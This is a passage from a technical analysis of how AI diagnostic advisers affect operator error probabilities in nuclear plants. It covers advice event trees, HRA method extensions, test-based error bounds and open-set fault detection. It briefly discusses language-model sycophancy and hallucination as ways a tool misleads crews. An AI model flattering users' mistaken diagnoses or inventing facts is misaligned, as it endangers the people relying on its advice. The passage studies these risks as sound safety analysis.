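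It also asked for a check that the rules matched the real world, which logic can't provide. A consistency check compares the rules with one another, and a coverage check compares them with a list of faults. If the designers listed a ruptured steam generator tube and a steam line break, but never considered both together with failed radiation sensors, their rule base could pass both checks and still give the wrong diagnosis when all three occurred.

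The limit is easier to see in a formula:

P(wrong) = P(listed) × P(wrong | listed) + P(unlisted) × P(wrong | unlisted)

Here a "listed" fault is one that the designers considered. In an example with invented numbers, listed faults cause 95 percent of the relevant accidents. The aid is wrong in one in 1,000 of these accidents and in half of the others. The total probability of error is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.026. If verification removed every error on the listed faults, the total would fall only to 0.025.

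An expert system with a correct rule base could also be too slow. The IAEA report warns that response time may become very poor on a task that is within the system's scope but far from its usual work, and many accidents fit that description. It therefore recommends that developers give the best, average and worst times, including the time needed to collect the data and display the answer. The worst time is the useful one for an HRA. The report also recommends testing how the system behaves when a sensor fails or an operator makes a mistake.

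### From written rules to learned tools

In machine learning, the problem of unlisted faults appears as distribution shift. The gap is now in the training data instead of the designers' list, and it may be harder to find, because a list of faults is short enough for a plant engineer to read and criticize. The first term of the formula is also harder to estimate. A reviewer could show by logic that an expert system's rules gave the intended answer for a listed fault, but usually has only test results for a trained classifier.

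Expert systems and classifiers can also respond differently to unfamiliar conditions. If no rule matches the readings, an expert system may give no diagnosis, so the crew at least knows it must make one without the system. A classifier with a fixed set of categories will assign one of them unless its designers have added a way to return no answer.

Some of the old difficulties largely disappear. A classifier has no written rules that could contradict one another, and its developers do not have to extract rules from experts in long interviews, which the Vienna group called very labor-intensive. Response time is usually less of a concern too, because a typical classifier does about the same amount of computation for every input, although a language model's response time still varies with the length of its answer.

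The IAEA report recommends that an expert system include an explanation module showing which rules it used and which hypotheses it confirmed, so that an expert could find and correct a faulty rule. A language model can write an explanation of its diagnosis, but that text is not a record of the computation that produced the diagnosis. Changing one rule in a well-divided rule base might require retesting only a small set of rules, whereas retraining a neural network can change its answer to any input.

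The crew's side of the problem has changed least, so the experiments of the 1980s and 1990s are still relevant to how advice affects people, though they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for a modern tool.

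## Adding right and wrong advice to a model of operator action

An operator with a diagnostic tool can fail in two ways that an operator without one can't, by dropping a correct diagnosis because the tool shows a wrong one, or by keeping a wrong diagnosis although the tool shows the right one. To cover both in one human error probability (HEP), an analyst needs to know how often the tool is wrong and what operators do when they disagree with it. Lee, Kim and Seong (2008) combined these quantities in a short equation in *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, published in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*. The paper long predates proposals to use language models in control rooms, and the diagnostic systems they had in mind used knowledge bases, neural networks or genetic algorithms, but the equation doesn't depend on how the tool works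 inside.

### The branches of the tree

In the tree, the operator's diagnosis is correct with probability b_c and wrong with probability b_w, and the tool's is correct with probability f_c and wrong with probability f_w. If both are correct, the assessment succeeds. If they disagree, the result depends on two more probabilities.

- q is the probability that an operator with a correct diagnosis keeps it when the tool's diagnosis is wrong.
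- r is the probability that an operator with a wrong diagnosis changes it when the tool's diagnosis is correct.

The probability of a correct assessment is then

P(correct) = b_c(f_c + f_w q) + b_w f_c r,

and the probability of failure is whatever remains:

P(failure) = b_c f_w(1 − q) + b_w f_c(1 − r) + b_w f_w.

Suppose the operator alone is wrong 1 percent of the time, and q and r are both 0.5. The table gives the failure probability for three tools of different quality.

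| How the failure happens | Tool wrong 0.1% of the time | Tool wrong 1% | Tool wrong 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice misleads an operator who was right | 0.000495 | 0.004950 | 0.024750 |
| An operator who was wrong rejects correct advice | 0.004995 | 0.004950 | 0.004750 |
| Operator and tool are both wrong | 0.000010 | 0.000100 | 0.000500 |
| Total | 0.0055 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |

The HEP stays at 0.01 if the tool is right 99 percent of the time, but triples if it is right 95 percent of the time. A perfect tool could only halve the HEP, because half of the mistaken operators would still reject its advice.

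The tree counts every case in which the operator and the tool are both wrong as a failure, although an operator who sees that the tool has a different wrong diagnosis might go back to the instruments and find the right one. The tree also leaves out time. If an operator spends ten minutes settling a disagreement with the tool, those minutes belong in a separate estimate of whether the crew acts soon enough.

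### How good the tool has to be

A tool lowers the HEP if it rescues more mistaken operators than it misleads correct ones. The two effects balance when b_c f_w(1 − q) = b_w f_c r, which rearranges to

f_w / f_c = (b_w / b_c) × r / (1 − q).

The left side is the odds that the tool is wrong, and b_w / b_c is the odds that the operator is wrong. The last factor describes how well the operator handles disagreements. For an operator who is wrong 1 percent of the time, the break-even points are as follows.

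| Operator's response to disagreement | q | r | Tool must be wrong less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| Follows it half the time, right or wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Usually resists wrong advice | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Usually resists wrong advice and accepts correct advice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.3% |
| Usually does the opposite | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.43% |

The top two rows have the same break-even point because q + r = 1 in both. This means the operator follows the tool equally often whether its advice is right or wrong, and so can't tell good advice from bad. The failure probability is then a weighted average of the operator's and the tool's, so the tool helps only if it is better than the operator. A tool worse than the operator can still help if q + r is greater than 1, because the operator then has some ability to recognize which of the two is right.

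The values that Lee and colleagues assumed look odd when read this way. They set q and r at 0.5 for skilled operators, who therefore follow the tool in half of all disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. They set both at 0.3 for novices, so a novice follows 70 percent of the wrong advice but only 30 percent of the correct advice. A novice who trusted the tool too much would have a low q but a high r.

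The break-even point also depends on how difficult the task is. With q and r at 0.5, an operator who fails one time in ten would benefit from any tool that is wrong less than 10 percent of the time, while an operator who fails one time in 1,000 needs a tool that is wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time. Advice is therefore most useful in accidents that crews find hard, provided the tool is not also more error-prone in those accidents.

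*PSA Integration*, a page on adding AI advice to plant risk models in Michael Hildebrandt's *Nuclear AI Wiki*, reports that two inputs dominate the uncertainty, the tool's reliability and the operator's tendency to follow it without checking. This is consistent with the equation, in which raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the failure probability from 0.030 to about 0.010 for the tool that is wrong 5 percent of the time.

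The comparison assumes that operators make their own diagnosis as carefully with the tool as without it. If they check fewer instruments because they rely on the tool, and b_w rises from 0.01 to 0.02, a perfect tool with r = 0.5 only brings the HEP back to 0.01.

### When the tool and the operator err together

The equation multiplies b_w by f_w, as if the operator's errors and the tool's were independent. An analyst can drop that assumption by writing J for the probability that both are wrong. The failure probability becomes

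P(failure) = (1 − q)f_w + (1 − r)b_w + (q + r − 1)J.

In the next table, the operator and the tool are each wrong 1 percent of the time on average, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

| Share of the operator's errors that the tool also makes | q = r = 0.3 | q = r = 0.5 | q = r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.0140 | 0.0100 | 0.0041 |
| 50% | 0.0120 | 0.0100 | 0.0070 |
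| 100% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

For operators who judge advice well, the tool cuts HEP by more than half when its errors are independent of theirs and does nothing when the errors are fully shared. At q = r = 0.5, the 2008 values for skilled operators, sharing errors makes no difference, so an analyst who tested shared errors with those values would wrongly conclude that they don't matter. The column for q = r = 0.3 improves as the errors overlap, but only because wrong advice then overturns fewer correct diagnoses.

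Errors can overlap without a shared sensor because some accidents are harder than others. Suppose that the operator and the tool are each wrong in 0.1 percent of easy accidents and 9.1 percent of hard ones, and that one accident in ten is hard. Each is still wrong in 1 percent of accidents overall, but they are wrong together about eight times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. With q and r at 0.8, the HEP rises only from 0.0041 to 0.0045, so varying difficulty raises it much less in this example than a cause that misleads both every time. A failed sensor that feeds both the display and the tool has a larger effect than the table shows, since it also raises b_w and f_w and lowers q.

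Language models can also cause the operator and the tool to make the same error. Hildebrandt's page on *ATHEANA*, a method for finding situations that lead people into error, warns of sycophancy, the tendency of these models to agree with their users. If an operator types "I think this is a steam line break, what should I do?", the tool may be more likely to give wrong advice when the operator is wrong. Forming a view before consulting the tool protects operators less if they then tell the tool what they think.

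### A ruptured tube with failed pressure sensors

Lee and colleagues built the tree into a larger model of one accident, a ruptured steam generator tube in a 900-megawatt Westinghouse reactor of a type used in South Korea. In their scenario, a common-cause failure has also disabled the pressure sensors for the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the reactor's coolant pressure. Simulator runs showed that the plant would then neither shut down the reactor nor start injecting emergency cooling water automatically. The operator has to recognize the accident, shut down the reactor by hand and isolate the damaged steam generator.

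The study models the operator as a Bayesian belief network, a set of linked probabilities that a computer updates as evidence comes in. The network starts with a probability of 0.9997 that the plant is running normally and 0.0001 for each of three accidents: a loss of coolant, a ruptured tube and a steam line break. It updates these probabilities from 15 indicators, allowing a 0.001 chance that any given sensor has failed. For a skilled operator without aids, the network gave a 0.99249 probability of the correct diagnosis. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of misreading an indicator, skipping a step in a procedure or operating the wrong control from a 1983 NRC handbook.

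They then added up to four aids: digital indicators, a fault diagnosis tool, computerized procedures that let the operator check off each step, and a validation system that interrupts an action it classifies as wrong and warns the operator. The diagnosis tool and the validation system were still in development, so the researchers assumed three levels of reliability for them. The results below are for a skilled operator who has to trip the reactor.

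| Aids in use | Failure probability, tools 99.9% reliable | 99% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (analog indicators) | 0.017444 | 0.017444 | 0.017444 |
| Digital indicators | 0.014512 | 0.014512 | 0.014512 |
| Diagnosis tool, analog indicators | 0.013964 | 0.016632 | 0.029161 |
| Diagnosis tool, digital indicators | 0.011974 | 0.014180 | 0.026337 |
| Computerized procedures, analog indicators | 0.013897 | 0.013897 | 0.013897 |
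| Diagnosis tool, digital indicators and procedures | 0.004988 | 0.009477 | 0.019453 |
| All four aids | 0.004988 | 0.009477 | 0.019453 |

With all the aids, the failure probability falls by 71 percent if the tools are 99.9 percent reliable and by 46 percent if they are 99 percent reliable, but it rises by 12 percent if they are 95 percent reliable. These figures come from the whole network, so the simple equation alone doesn't reproduce them, though they follow the same pattern.

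That 12 percent understates the harm from the diagnosis tool. Adding only the 95 percent version to analog indicators raises the failure probability by two thirds, but the other aids in the full set offset most of that increase. An operator with only computerized procedures has a failure probability of 0.013897, which is lower than with the full set at 95 percent. The procedures alone also reduce the failure probability about as much as a diagnosis tool that is right 999 times in 1,000.

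None of the seven cases combines digital indicators and computerized procedures without the diagnosis tool, so an analyst can't directly compare an otherwise modern control room with and without the tool. The procedures lower the failure probability by about 0.0035 when the operator has only analog indicators, but by about 0.0070 when the operator also has digital indicators and a 99.9 percent diagnosis tool. Subtracting each reduction from the result for digital indicators puts the missing case somewhere between 0.0075 and 0.011. The full set with a 99 percent tool has a failure probability of 0.0095, which is within that range, so adding the tool might lower or raise the failure probability.

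The same discrepancy weakens one of the study's conclusions. Lee and colleagues found that the combined aids lowered the failure probability by 0.0125, more than the 0.0100 sum of their separate effects, and took this as a sign that designers should integrate them. But when an operator must complete several steps, each with a small chance of failure, improving one step should lower the total failure probability by about the same amount regardless of the other steps. The extra benefit comes mostly from the procedures counting for twice as much in one case as in the other.

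They also concluded that the aids help novices more than skilled operators. This is true in absolute terms, since the best tools reduce the failure probability by 0.0164 for a novice and 0.0125 for a skilled operator. But the proportional reductions are almost equal, at 70 and 71 percent.

In the task of isolating the damaged steam generator, a skilled operator's failure probability falls from 0.022820 to 0.006651 with the best tools, and to 0.021205 even with tools that are 95 percent reliable. The validation system accounts for about 0.0015 of the improvement at every level of reliability. In the model it never raises the failure probability, because its equation covers only wrong actions, which the system either catches or misses. A real system would sometimes interrupt a correct action, and the operator would lose time or might abandon the action. The model omits these false alarms, although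 it does include bad advice from the diagnosis tool.

A larger weakness is that the diagnosis tool's assumed reliability stays at 95, 99 or 99.9 percent, even though the scenario arises because failed sensors give wrong pressure readings. A tool that uses those readings might be much less reliable in this accident than on average.

Lee and colleagues call the work a feasibility study. It models one operator instead of a crew, and they say the results depend heavily on the assumed values and that experiments should follow. A related thesis from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, *Development and quantitative effect estimation of an integrated decision support system*, describes an actual diagnosis aid, built from two kinds of neural network, and its partly experimental evaluation.

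### What a single multiplier hides

The simpler course is to leave out the tree and apply one more performance-shaping factor to the old HEP. *SPAR-H*, another page of Hildebrandt's wiki, outlines such an extension with one multiplier for the tool's reliability and another for how well the operator's trust matches it. The equation for the tree shows what goes wrong. It can be rewritten as

P(failure) = b_w(1 − r f_c) + b_c f_w(1 − q).

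The first term acts as a multiplier because it reduces the old HEP in proportion. The second term, the chance that wrong advice spoils a correct diagnosis, hardly depends on the old HEP, so it is about as large for an easy task as for a moderately hard one. With q and r at 0.5 and a tool that is wrong 1 percent of the time, the correct multiplier varies tenfold from one task to another.

| HEP without the tool | HEP with the tool | Multiplier |
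|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0055 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.55 |

An analyst might find in one simulator exercise that a tool nearly halves errors on a hard diagnosis. If the analyst then applied the same factor throughout the PRA, the model would show a benefit even on easy tasks where the tool multiplies the error rate by more than five.

A multiplier also hides a change in the kind of failure. In the middle row, the tool seems to have no effect on risk because the HEP stays at 0.01, even though almost half of the failures now come from operators who were right until they saw the tool's advice. Some of them will do something harmful, such as isolating the healthy steam generator, where an operator without the tool would have done nothing.

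Take again the invented sequence with a frequency of 1 in a million per year, in which the disturbance occurs 0.01 times a year and the automatic backup fails with probability 0.01. Suppose that the backup fails with probability 0.1 after an action based on wrong advice. With the tool, the frequency is then

0.01 × (0.00505 × 0.01 + 0.00495 × 0.1) ≈ 5.5 in a million per year.

The HEP is unchanged and the risk is more than five times as high.

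### New failure events, and how they overlap

Nuclear AI Wiki calls for new human failure events, which would keep the branches visible. They include following wrong advice, overriding correct advice, and failing to notice that the tool has made something up. *PSA Integration* turns the first two into a four-way branch, in which the advice is right or wrong and the operator follows or overrides it.

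Unlike the 2008 tree, the four-way branch leaves out what the operator thought before seeing the advice. An operator who overrides wrong advice counts as a success, but may have chosen a different wrong diagnosis. In the example with b_w = 0.01 and r = 0.5, operators accept correct advice 99.5 percent of the time, but nearly all of those who accept it had already reached the right diagnosis themselves, and half of those who needed the tool's help rejected it. An analyst who sees only the acceptance rate can therefore overestimate how well operators use the tool. To estimate q and r, an experimenter has to record the operator's own diagnosis before the advice appears.

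In the 2008 tree, operators who override correct advice had already made the wrong diagnosis and would have failed without the tool, so the old HEP includes their failures. An analyst who keeps the old HEP and adds an event for overriding correct advice counts those failures twice. However, the old HEP does not include the failures of operators who had the right diagnosis but followed wrong advice.

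The third event concerns hallucination, the term language model developers use for fluent output with no basis in fact. A crew that acts on an invented diagnosis has also followed an incorrect recommendation, so the analyst should count one event, perhaps with fabrication as one of its causes in a fault tree. A separate event makes more sense when the main recommendation is correct. For example, a tool might correctly diagnose a ruptured tube but add that a relief valve has closed when it is still open. The crew's next action would be right, and the event belongs at the later step where the false belief about the valve would do harm.

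### Fitting the branches into existing methods

Hildebrandt's notes compare three established HRA methods and conclude that none of them, in its standard form, can model AI advice. *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* recommends using all three in sequence: ATHEANA to find the dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to work out how people would fail in them, and SPAR-H to calculate the probability of failure.

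| Method | Proposed extension for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ATHEANA | Treat wrong advice as a condition that makes an unsafe act look correct | Gives little numerical output |
| IDHEAS-ECA | Add failures specific to AI to the existing mental functions | The function proposed for teamwork with AI does not cover the control room crew |
| SPAR-H | Add multipliers for the tool's reliability and the operator's trust | One multiplier can't represent both rescue and misdirection |

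ATHEANA starts from error-forcing contexts, which are combinations of plant conditions and human factors that make the wrong action seem reasonable. For an AI tool, the analyst would ask which plant conditions could make it give wrong advice, whether that advice would fit what the crew already expects, and what would lead the crew to follow it. The answers identify conditions in which f_w is high while q is low, which an average over all accidents would not show. The method also suits errors of commission, because analysts use it to find situations in which a crew has good reason to take the wrong action.

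The IDHEAS-ECA manual, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022), defines the fifth of the method's mental functions as coordination between teams, such as the control room crew and operators elsewhere in the plant, and excludes interaction within a crew. The wiki's page on *IDHEAS-ECA* instead calls this function teamwork and describes it as already modeling how crew members interact, so that an analyst could treat the AI as another member of the crew. The wiki therefore describes IDHEAS-ECA as the most natural of the three methods to extend. An earlier NRC review of research on cognition lists "teamwork" as the fifth function, which may explain the confusion.

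Because of this mistake, an analyst who followed the wiki would put an AI adviser in the control room under the wrong function. The manual puts information sharing and peer checking within a crew under the other four functions, so a tool that suggests a diagnosis would come under understanding, and a tool that recommends an action would come under decision-making. Coordination between teams might still be the right function for an AI tool at a remote support center that sends advice to the control room.

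Most of Hildebrandt's proposed failure modes still apply after the correction. Mode confusion, in which an operator misunderstands what the tool is doing or how certain its output is, is already classified under understanding. q and r measure what the wiki calls reconciliation failure, in which the operator accepts or dismisses the advice instead of investigating a disagreement. This failure would move from teamwork to understanding or decision-making.

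The numbers in IDHEAS-ECA are harder to adapt. Where its developers had evidence that a condition affects performance but no error rates for it, they assigned a provisional weight of 1.1 or 1.2, which raises the error probability by 10 or 20 percent. Those weights would be far too small for wrong advice. In the worked example, the operator's failure probability is 0.005 when the tool is right and 0.505 when it is wrong, about 100 times as high.

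The manual also lets analysts credit recovery, the chance that someone notices and corrects an error in time, but gives no values for it. For a related method limited to well-trained control room procedures, experts estimated that recovery could lower the HEP by a factor of 2 to 20. For a correct tool, r = 0.5 corresponds to a factor of 2 and r = 0.95 to a factor of 20. But a recovery factor can only lower the HEP, so an analyst who models the tool this way leaves out the operators it misleads.

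Someone has to identify a failure event before SPAR-H can be used. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) states that the method only assigns probabilities to events already in the risk model. This supports the wiki's advice to use SPAR-H last, but doing so doesn't solve the problem with multipliers.

A simple way around that problem is to run any of the quantitative methods twice, once on the assumption that the advice is right and once that it is wrong, and then combine the results:

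HEP = f_c × HEP(advice right) + f_w × HEP(advice wrong).

With the figures from the worked example, this is 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 0.01, the same as the tree gives. In SPAR-H, the run with wrong advice would need a multiplier of about 50 on the base value of 0.01. The nearest existing category is the worst rating for the human-machine interface, which Whaley and colleagues apply to missing or misleading instruments. The match isn't exact, because they mean cases where the correct information is not available from any source, while an operator with a wrong diagnosis on one screen may still have accurate gauges on the next.

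Two runs also make it easier to handle several actions in one accident, because the analyst can carry the assumption of right or wrong advice through the whole sequence. The existing rules for dependence don't include this assumption. The NRC's guidance for the IDHEAS methods describes how the failure of one human action changes the conditions for later ones, but it doesn't cover errors by a tool. Whaley and colleagues trace dependence to a mistaken picture of the accident that persists from one action to the next, and say that new information from any source can correct it. Correct advice could provide that information, but wrong advice that agrees with the crew's mistake would make the mistake harder to correct.

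SPAR-H also has a rule that raises the assumed dependence when several people check the same work, but an analyst should not apply it to an AI tool acting as a second checker. The rule covers a colleague working beside the operator, and it depends on how well the two know and trust each other.

All of these extensions still lack data. The wiki's page on *Performance Shaping Factors* suggests further factors, such as how specific a recommendation is, since precise but wrong advice may mislead an operator more than a vague remark. The page gives no measured values for them. As of April 2026, the notes describe every number for AI-assisted operation as illustrative.

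Until measurements exist, *PSA Integration* proposes a screening test. The analyst assumes pessimistic values for the tool's reliability and for the operator's tendency to follow it blindly, then checks whether the tool still lowers the risk. Blind trust lowers q, the chance that operators reject wrong advice when they were right, but raises r, the chance that they accept correct advice when they were wrong. Changing both therefore makes blind trust look less harmful than it should. Setting both to zero is too pessimistic, because an operator who never accepts correct advice can't benefit from any tool. A workable compromise is to set q to 0 and r to 0.5. For a task with an unaided HEP of 0.01, the tool then passes if it is wrong less than about 0.5 percent of the time in that accident.

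## Estimating how often a tool fails in rare plant transients

To screen an advisory tool, an analyst needs its error rate in one particular accident. But developers usually report accuracy across all their test data, and most data from a working plant describe normal operation.

Suppose a diagnostic tool classifies the plant's state once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. During a one-hour accident, it gives the wrong diagnosis every time. If it is right the rest of the year, its accuracy for the year is still 99.99 percent. But the event tree uses the tool's error probability after an accident has begun, which in this example is 1.

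### An error rate for each accident

The reasoning behind this comes from conventional software reliability, which Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies to newer systems. Software meets many possible demands x, each with a probability P(x), and these probabilities together form its operational profile. If F(x) is 1 when the software fails on a demand and 0 when it succeeds, then

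P(failure on demand) = Σ P(x) × F(x).

Two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because they make different demands on it. A tool's failure rate can likewise differ between two accident sequences in one PRA. For a sequence that begins with a steam generator tube rupture, the profile of demands contains only tube ruptures, of various sizes and locations, combined with any other failures the sequence specifies.

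A fault of little concern to most users can therefore be very important in a PRA. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent only 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. But once in 5,000 years is 200 times in a million years, or four times the median core damage frequency of US reactors. The analyst can't ignore such a fault if the condition that triggers it is itself an accident.

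### What a run of successful tests can show

If a tool fails with probability p, it has a probability of (1 − p)^n of passing n independent tests without an error. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that would make such a clean run only 5 percent likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Tests without an error | 95% upper limit on the error probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
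| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing that a tool is wrong less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 tests with no errors, and showing that it is wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time takes about 3,000. If the tool makes one error, showing the 1 percent rate takes 473 tests.

US guidance compares mean values, rather than upper limits, with its risk limits. Under the Jeffreys prior, a common starting assumption in PRA data analysis, n tests without an error give a mean error probability of 0.5/(n + 1). For 27 tests, the mean is 1.8 percent, while the upper limit is 10.5 percent. The mean is a legitimate best estimate, but it depends on the same conditions as the upper limit.

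Zhao notes that any probability of failure on demand assumes independence and an unchanging failure process. The tests must also come from the profile of real demands, and the tester must be able to judge correctly whether each answer was a failure. Testers may choose hard cases more often than they occur in use, but then they have to reweight the results, which requires knowing how often each case actually occurs.

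Samples drawn from plant data can easily fail to be independent. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, trained accident classifiers on 81 simulated accidents. They cut each accident into 31 overlapping five-minute windows, which gave 2,511 samples. Neighboring windows share all but ten seconds of their data, so a classifier that gets one right will almost always get the next one right too. The upper limit on a tool's failure rate would be 0.12 percent if it passed 2,511 independent tests, but 3.6 percent if it passed only 81, one for each accident.

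### Accidents outside the test set

Distribution shift can take several forms in a plant. The fault may be missing from the tool's training data, or more severe than any example of it there. The plant may be running at reduced power when the fault occurs, or a sensor may have failed as well. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) notes that historical data usually don't cover every fault, especially the rare ones.

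As with the unlisted faults of expert systems, more testing on known accidents soon does little to lower the limit on a tool's error rate. Suppose 5 percent of accidents differ from anything in the test set, and the analyst cautiously assumes the tool gets all of them wrong. Increasing the number of error-free tests from 300 to 3,000 then lowers the upper limit on the overall error rate only from 6.0 to 5.1 percent.

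For a single accident sequence, the share of unfamiliar accidents is often close to 0 or 1, so the analyst can check the sequence against the list of accidents in the test set. If the developer tested the tool on that accident in all its likely variations, the 3/n limit applies. Otherwise, tests on other accidents don't limit the error probability, however many there are, and the cautious value is 1.

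A developer can simulate thousands of accidents that no plant has ever had, but a tool trained on them learns the simulator's version of each accident. If the simulator has no model of a partly blocked valve, the training data won't include one, and a test on the same simulator won't expose the gap. Simulated data are also cleaner than plant data, so a tool may come to depend on patterns that noise would hide in a real plant.

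*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) provides some direct evidence that simulator results do not transfer. It compares how well detectors caught deliberate disturbances in a simulated process and in a real plant, and the detection rates from the simulation did not hold in the plant. Detectors that did relatively well in one tended to do relatively well in the other, so a simulator may still help a buyer choose between tools, but a PRA needs the absolute rate. Both processes ran almost entirely at steady state, so the comparison does not show how large the gap would be during a plant transient.

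### The NRC's recirculation pump study

NRC staff built a condition-monitoring tool to learn about the strengths and limits of the technology. *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) describes how they used a full-scope training simulator in place of a real plant. The tool monitored the two recirculation pumps, which drive water through the reactor core.

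The tool consisted of two neural networks. One was an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The researchers trained it on about four hours of steady full-power operation, so it reconstructed readings from that state well. Unfamiliar readings produced a larger reconstruction error, and the tool raised an alarm when the error passed a threshold.

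The other network, a classifier, identified the malfunction. Its data came from 3,000 one-minute simulations, 500 for each of six malfunctions: a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure in each pump. Every malfunction began abruptly, five seconds into the run, with a severity between 0.1 and 50 percent. The classifier had no category for normal operation and would report a malfunction for any input, so it could only be used after the detector had flagged an abnormality.

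Both networks used the same seven readings, which the researchers chose by expert judgment from the 46 they had recorded. The seven were reactor power and, for each pump, the flow rate and two seal pressures.

The classifier reached an accuracy of 99.92 percent. The researchers then ran the two networks together on 27 one-hour simulations of malfunctions with different severities and starting times. They had set the alarm threshold at the largest error in the training data, but normal fluctuations exceeded it, so they doubled the threshold. Such false alarms are to be expected, because if successive readings were independent, an hour of new normal data would have about a one in five chance of exceeding the largest error from four hours of training data, and a full day would have an 85 percent chance. Raising the threshold also makes small faults harder to detect, because they produce small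 errors.

With the higher threshold, the detector caught the malfunction in all 27 cases, in 7.4 seconds on average, and the classifier named every one correctly. If the cases were a random sample, the error probability could still be as high as 10.5 percent. Each type of malfunction appeared in only four or five cases, so the upper limit for any one type is about 50 percent. Both limits are optimistic because the researchers chose the cases by hand and adjusted the threshold during the evaluation.

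They then added an unplanned test, a leaking heat exchanger tube. The detector could not distinguish the leak from normal operation. They also trained a new classifier on the same readings, with the leak as a seventh category. It did worse than the original, and adding the leak also affected its training on the original six malfunctions. The researchers attribute both results to the choice of inputs, which did not capture the effects of the leak.

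More tests on the six original malfunctions would have improved the statistics without revealing this weakness. Changing the threshold would not have helped either. If a leak leaves all seven readings looking normal, the detector will alarm only at its false-alarm rate. An analyst should give the tool no credit for detecting that leak until it has another measurement that can reveal it.

Villarreal and colleagues list other conditions they did not test, including slowly developing faults and operation at reduced power before refueling. Neither network received data from a real plant.

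### Adding an "unknown" category

A classifier ordinarily assigns every input to one of its known categories. Open-set recognition lets it reject an input instead. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) says open-set recognition aims to classify known cases correctly and reject unknown ones, and warns that the range of possible unknowns is very large.

Kim, Chae and Koo used a method called OpenMax, which works on the raw scores that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. For each known accident, the software records the average pattern of scores and how far correctly classified training examples lie from it. It then measures how far a new input lies from each average. If the input is farther from accident n than nearly all the training examples were, a weight ω_n comes close to 1, and most of that accident's score v_n moves to the "unknown" category:

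new score for accident n = (1 − ω_n) v_n, score for "unknown" = Σ ω_n v_n.

The researchers used three accidents: a loss of coolant, a ruptured steam generator tube and a steam line break. They left each one out of training in turn to see whether OpenMax would reject it. For each omitted accident, they built three versions of the classifier that differed only in the activation function, the simple formula applied at each node of the network. All nine classifiers scored 100 percent on the accidents in their training data.

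When the missing accident was a loss of coolant or a ruptured tube, every version rejected all the samples. When it was a steam line break, the three versions rejected 99, 89 and 38 percent. The worst version would have misidentified the other 62 percent as known accidents, a failure that its perfect score on known accidents did not reveal. The researchers could not yet explain the difference. False rejections were a smaller problem, lowering accuracy on known accidents by at most 1.4 percentage points.

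Even the good results are somewhat optimistic. Kim, Chae and Koo report the setting with the highest average accuracy, and that average includes the accident they had left out. A developer can't tune a tool on an accident that nobody has thought of. Kim, Chae and Koo suggest deliberately leaving out a known accident and tuning on that, which is sensible but assumes that an unforeseen accident will resemble the known one.

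Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025) later trained a fault diagnosis method on four reactor coolant pump conditions, tuned it with two unfamiliar faults and tested it with three different ones (*Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*). The method has a separate autoencoder for each known condition and rejects an input that none of them reconstructs well. The table shows its accuracy on simulated vibration data, with known and unknown conditions counted together.

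| Method | One type of vibration image | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if the top probability is low | 76.6% | 76.1% |
| OpenMax | 67.8% | 91.6% |
| One autoencoder per condition | 85.6% | 99.7% |

As in the NRC study, the choice of input mattered a lot. On data from a laboratory test rig, the best method scored 99.0 percent with both types of image. These percentages combine missed unknowns with false rejections, which a PRA has to treat separately. Two of the three test faults were not entirely new, because they combined an unbalanced rotor with oil whirl, one of the faults used for tuning. Kim, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover actual nuclear plant conditions.

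*Known Meets Unknown* (2025) finds that a detector based on the classifier's uncertainty may fail to reject an unknown input that closely resembles a known class, and attributes this to real overlap in the data. In a plant, the equivalent is a new accident that looks like a familiar one, which is also the kind most likely to mislead the crew.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Novelty detectors can also check whether current readings resemble the training data. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, give each prediction a score of exp(−2D), where D is a scaled distance to the nearest training example. The score is 1 at a training example and falls toward 0 as the distance grows. They call it relative reliability, but an analyst can't enter it in a fault tree because it is not a probability. A score of 0.5, for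 example, does not mean that the prediction has an even chance of being wrong.

The analyst can use a count of how often the screen lets errors through. Chen and colleagues tested their screen on a neural network that predicted peak fuel temperature in a simulated experimental reactor after one of its two coolant pumps slowed down. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10 degrees Celsius. In the training data, the pump kept at least 51.6 percent of its normal speed. In a second, more severe set of transients that was not used in training, the pump slowed to between 38.7 percent and a complete stop.

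| Result | Same range as training | More severe, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
| Wrong prediction accepted | 635 | 400 |
| Correct prediction rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
| Wrong prediction rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |

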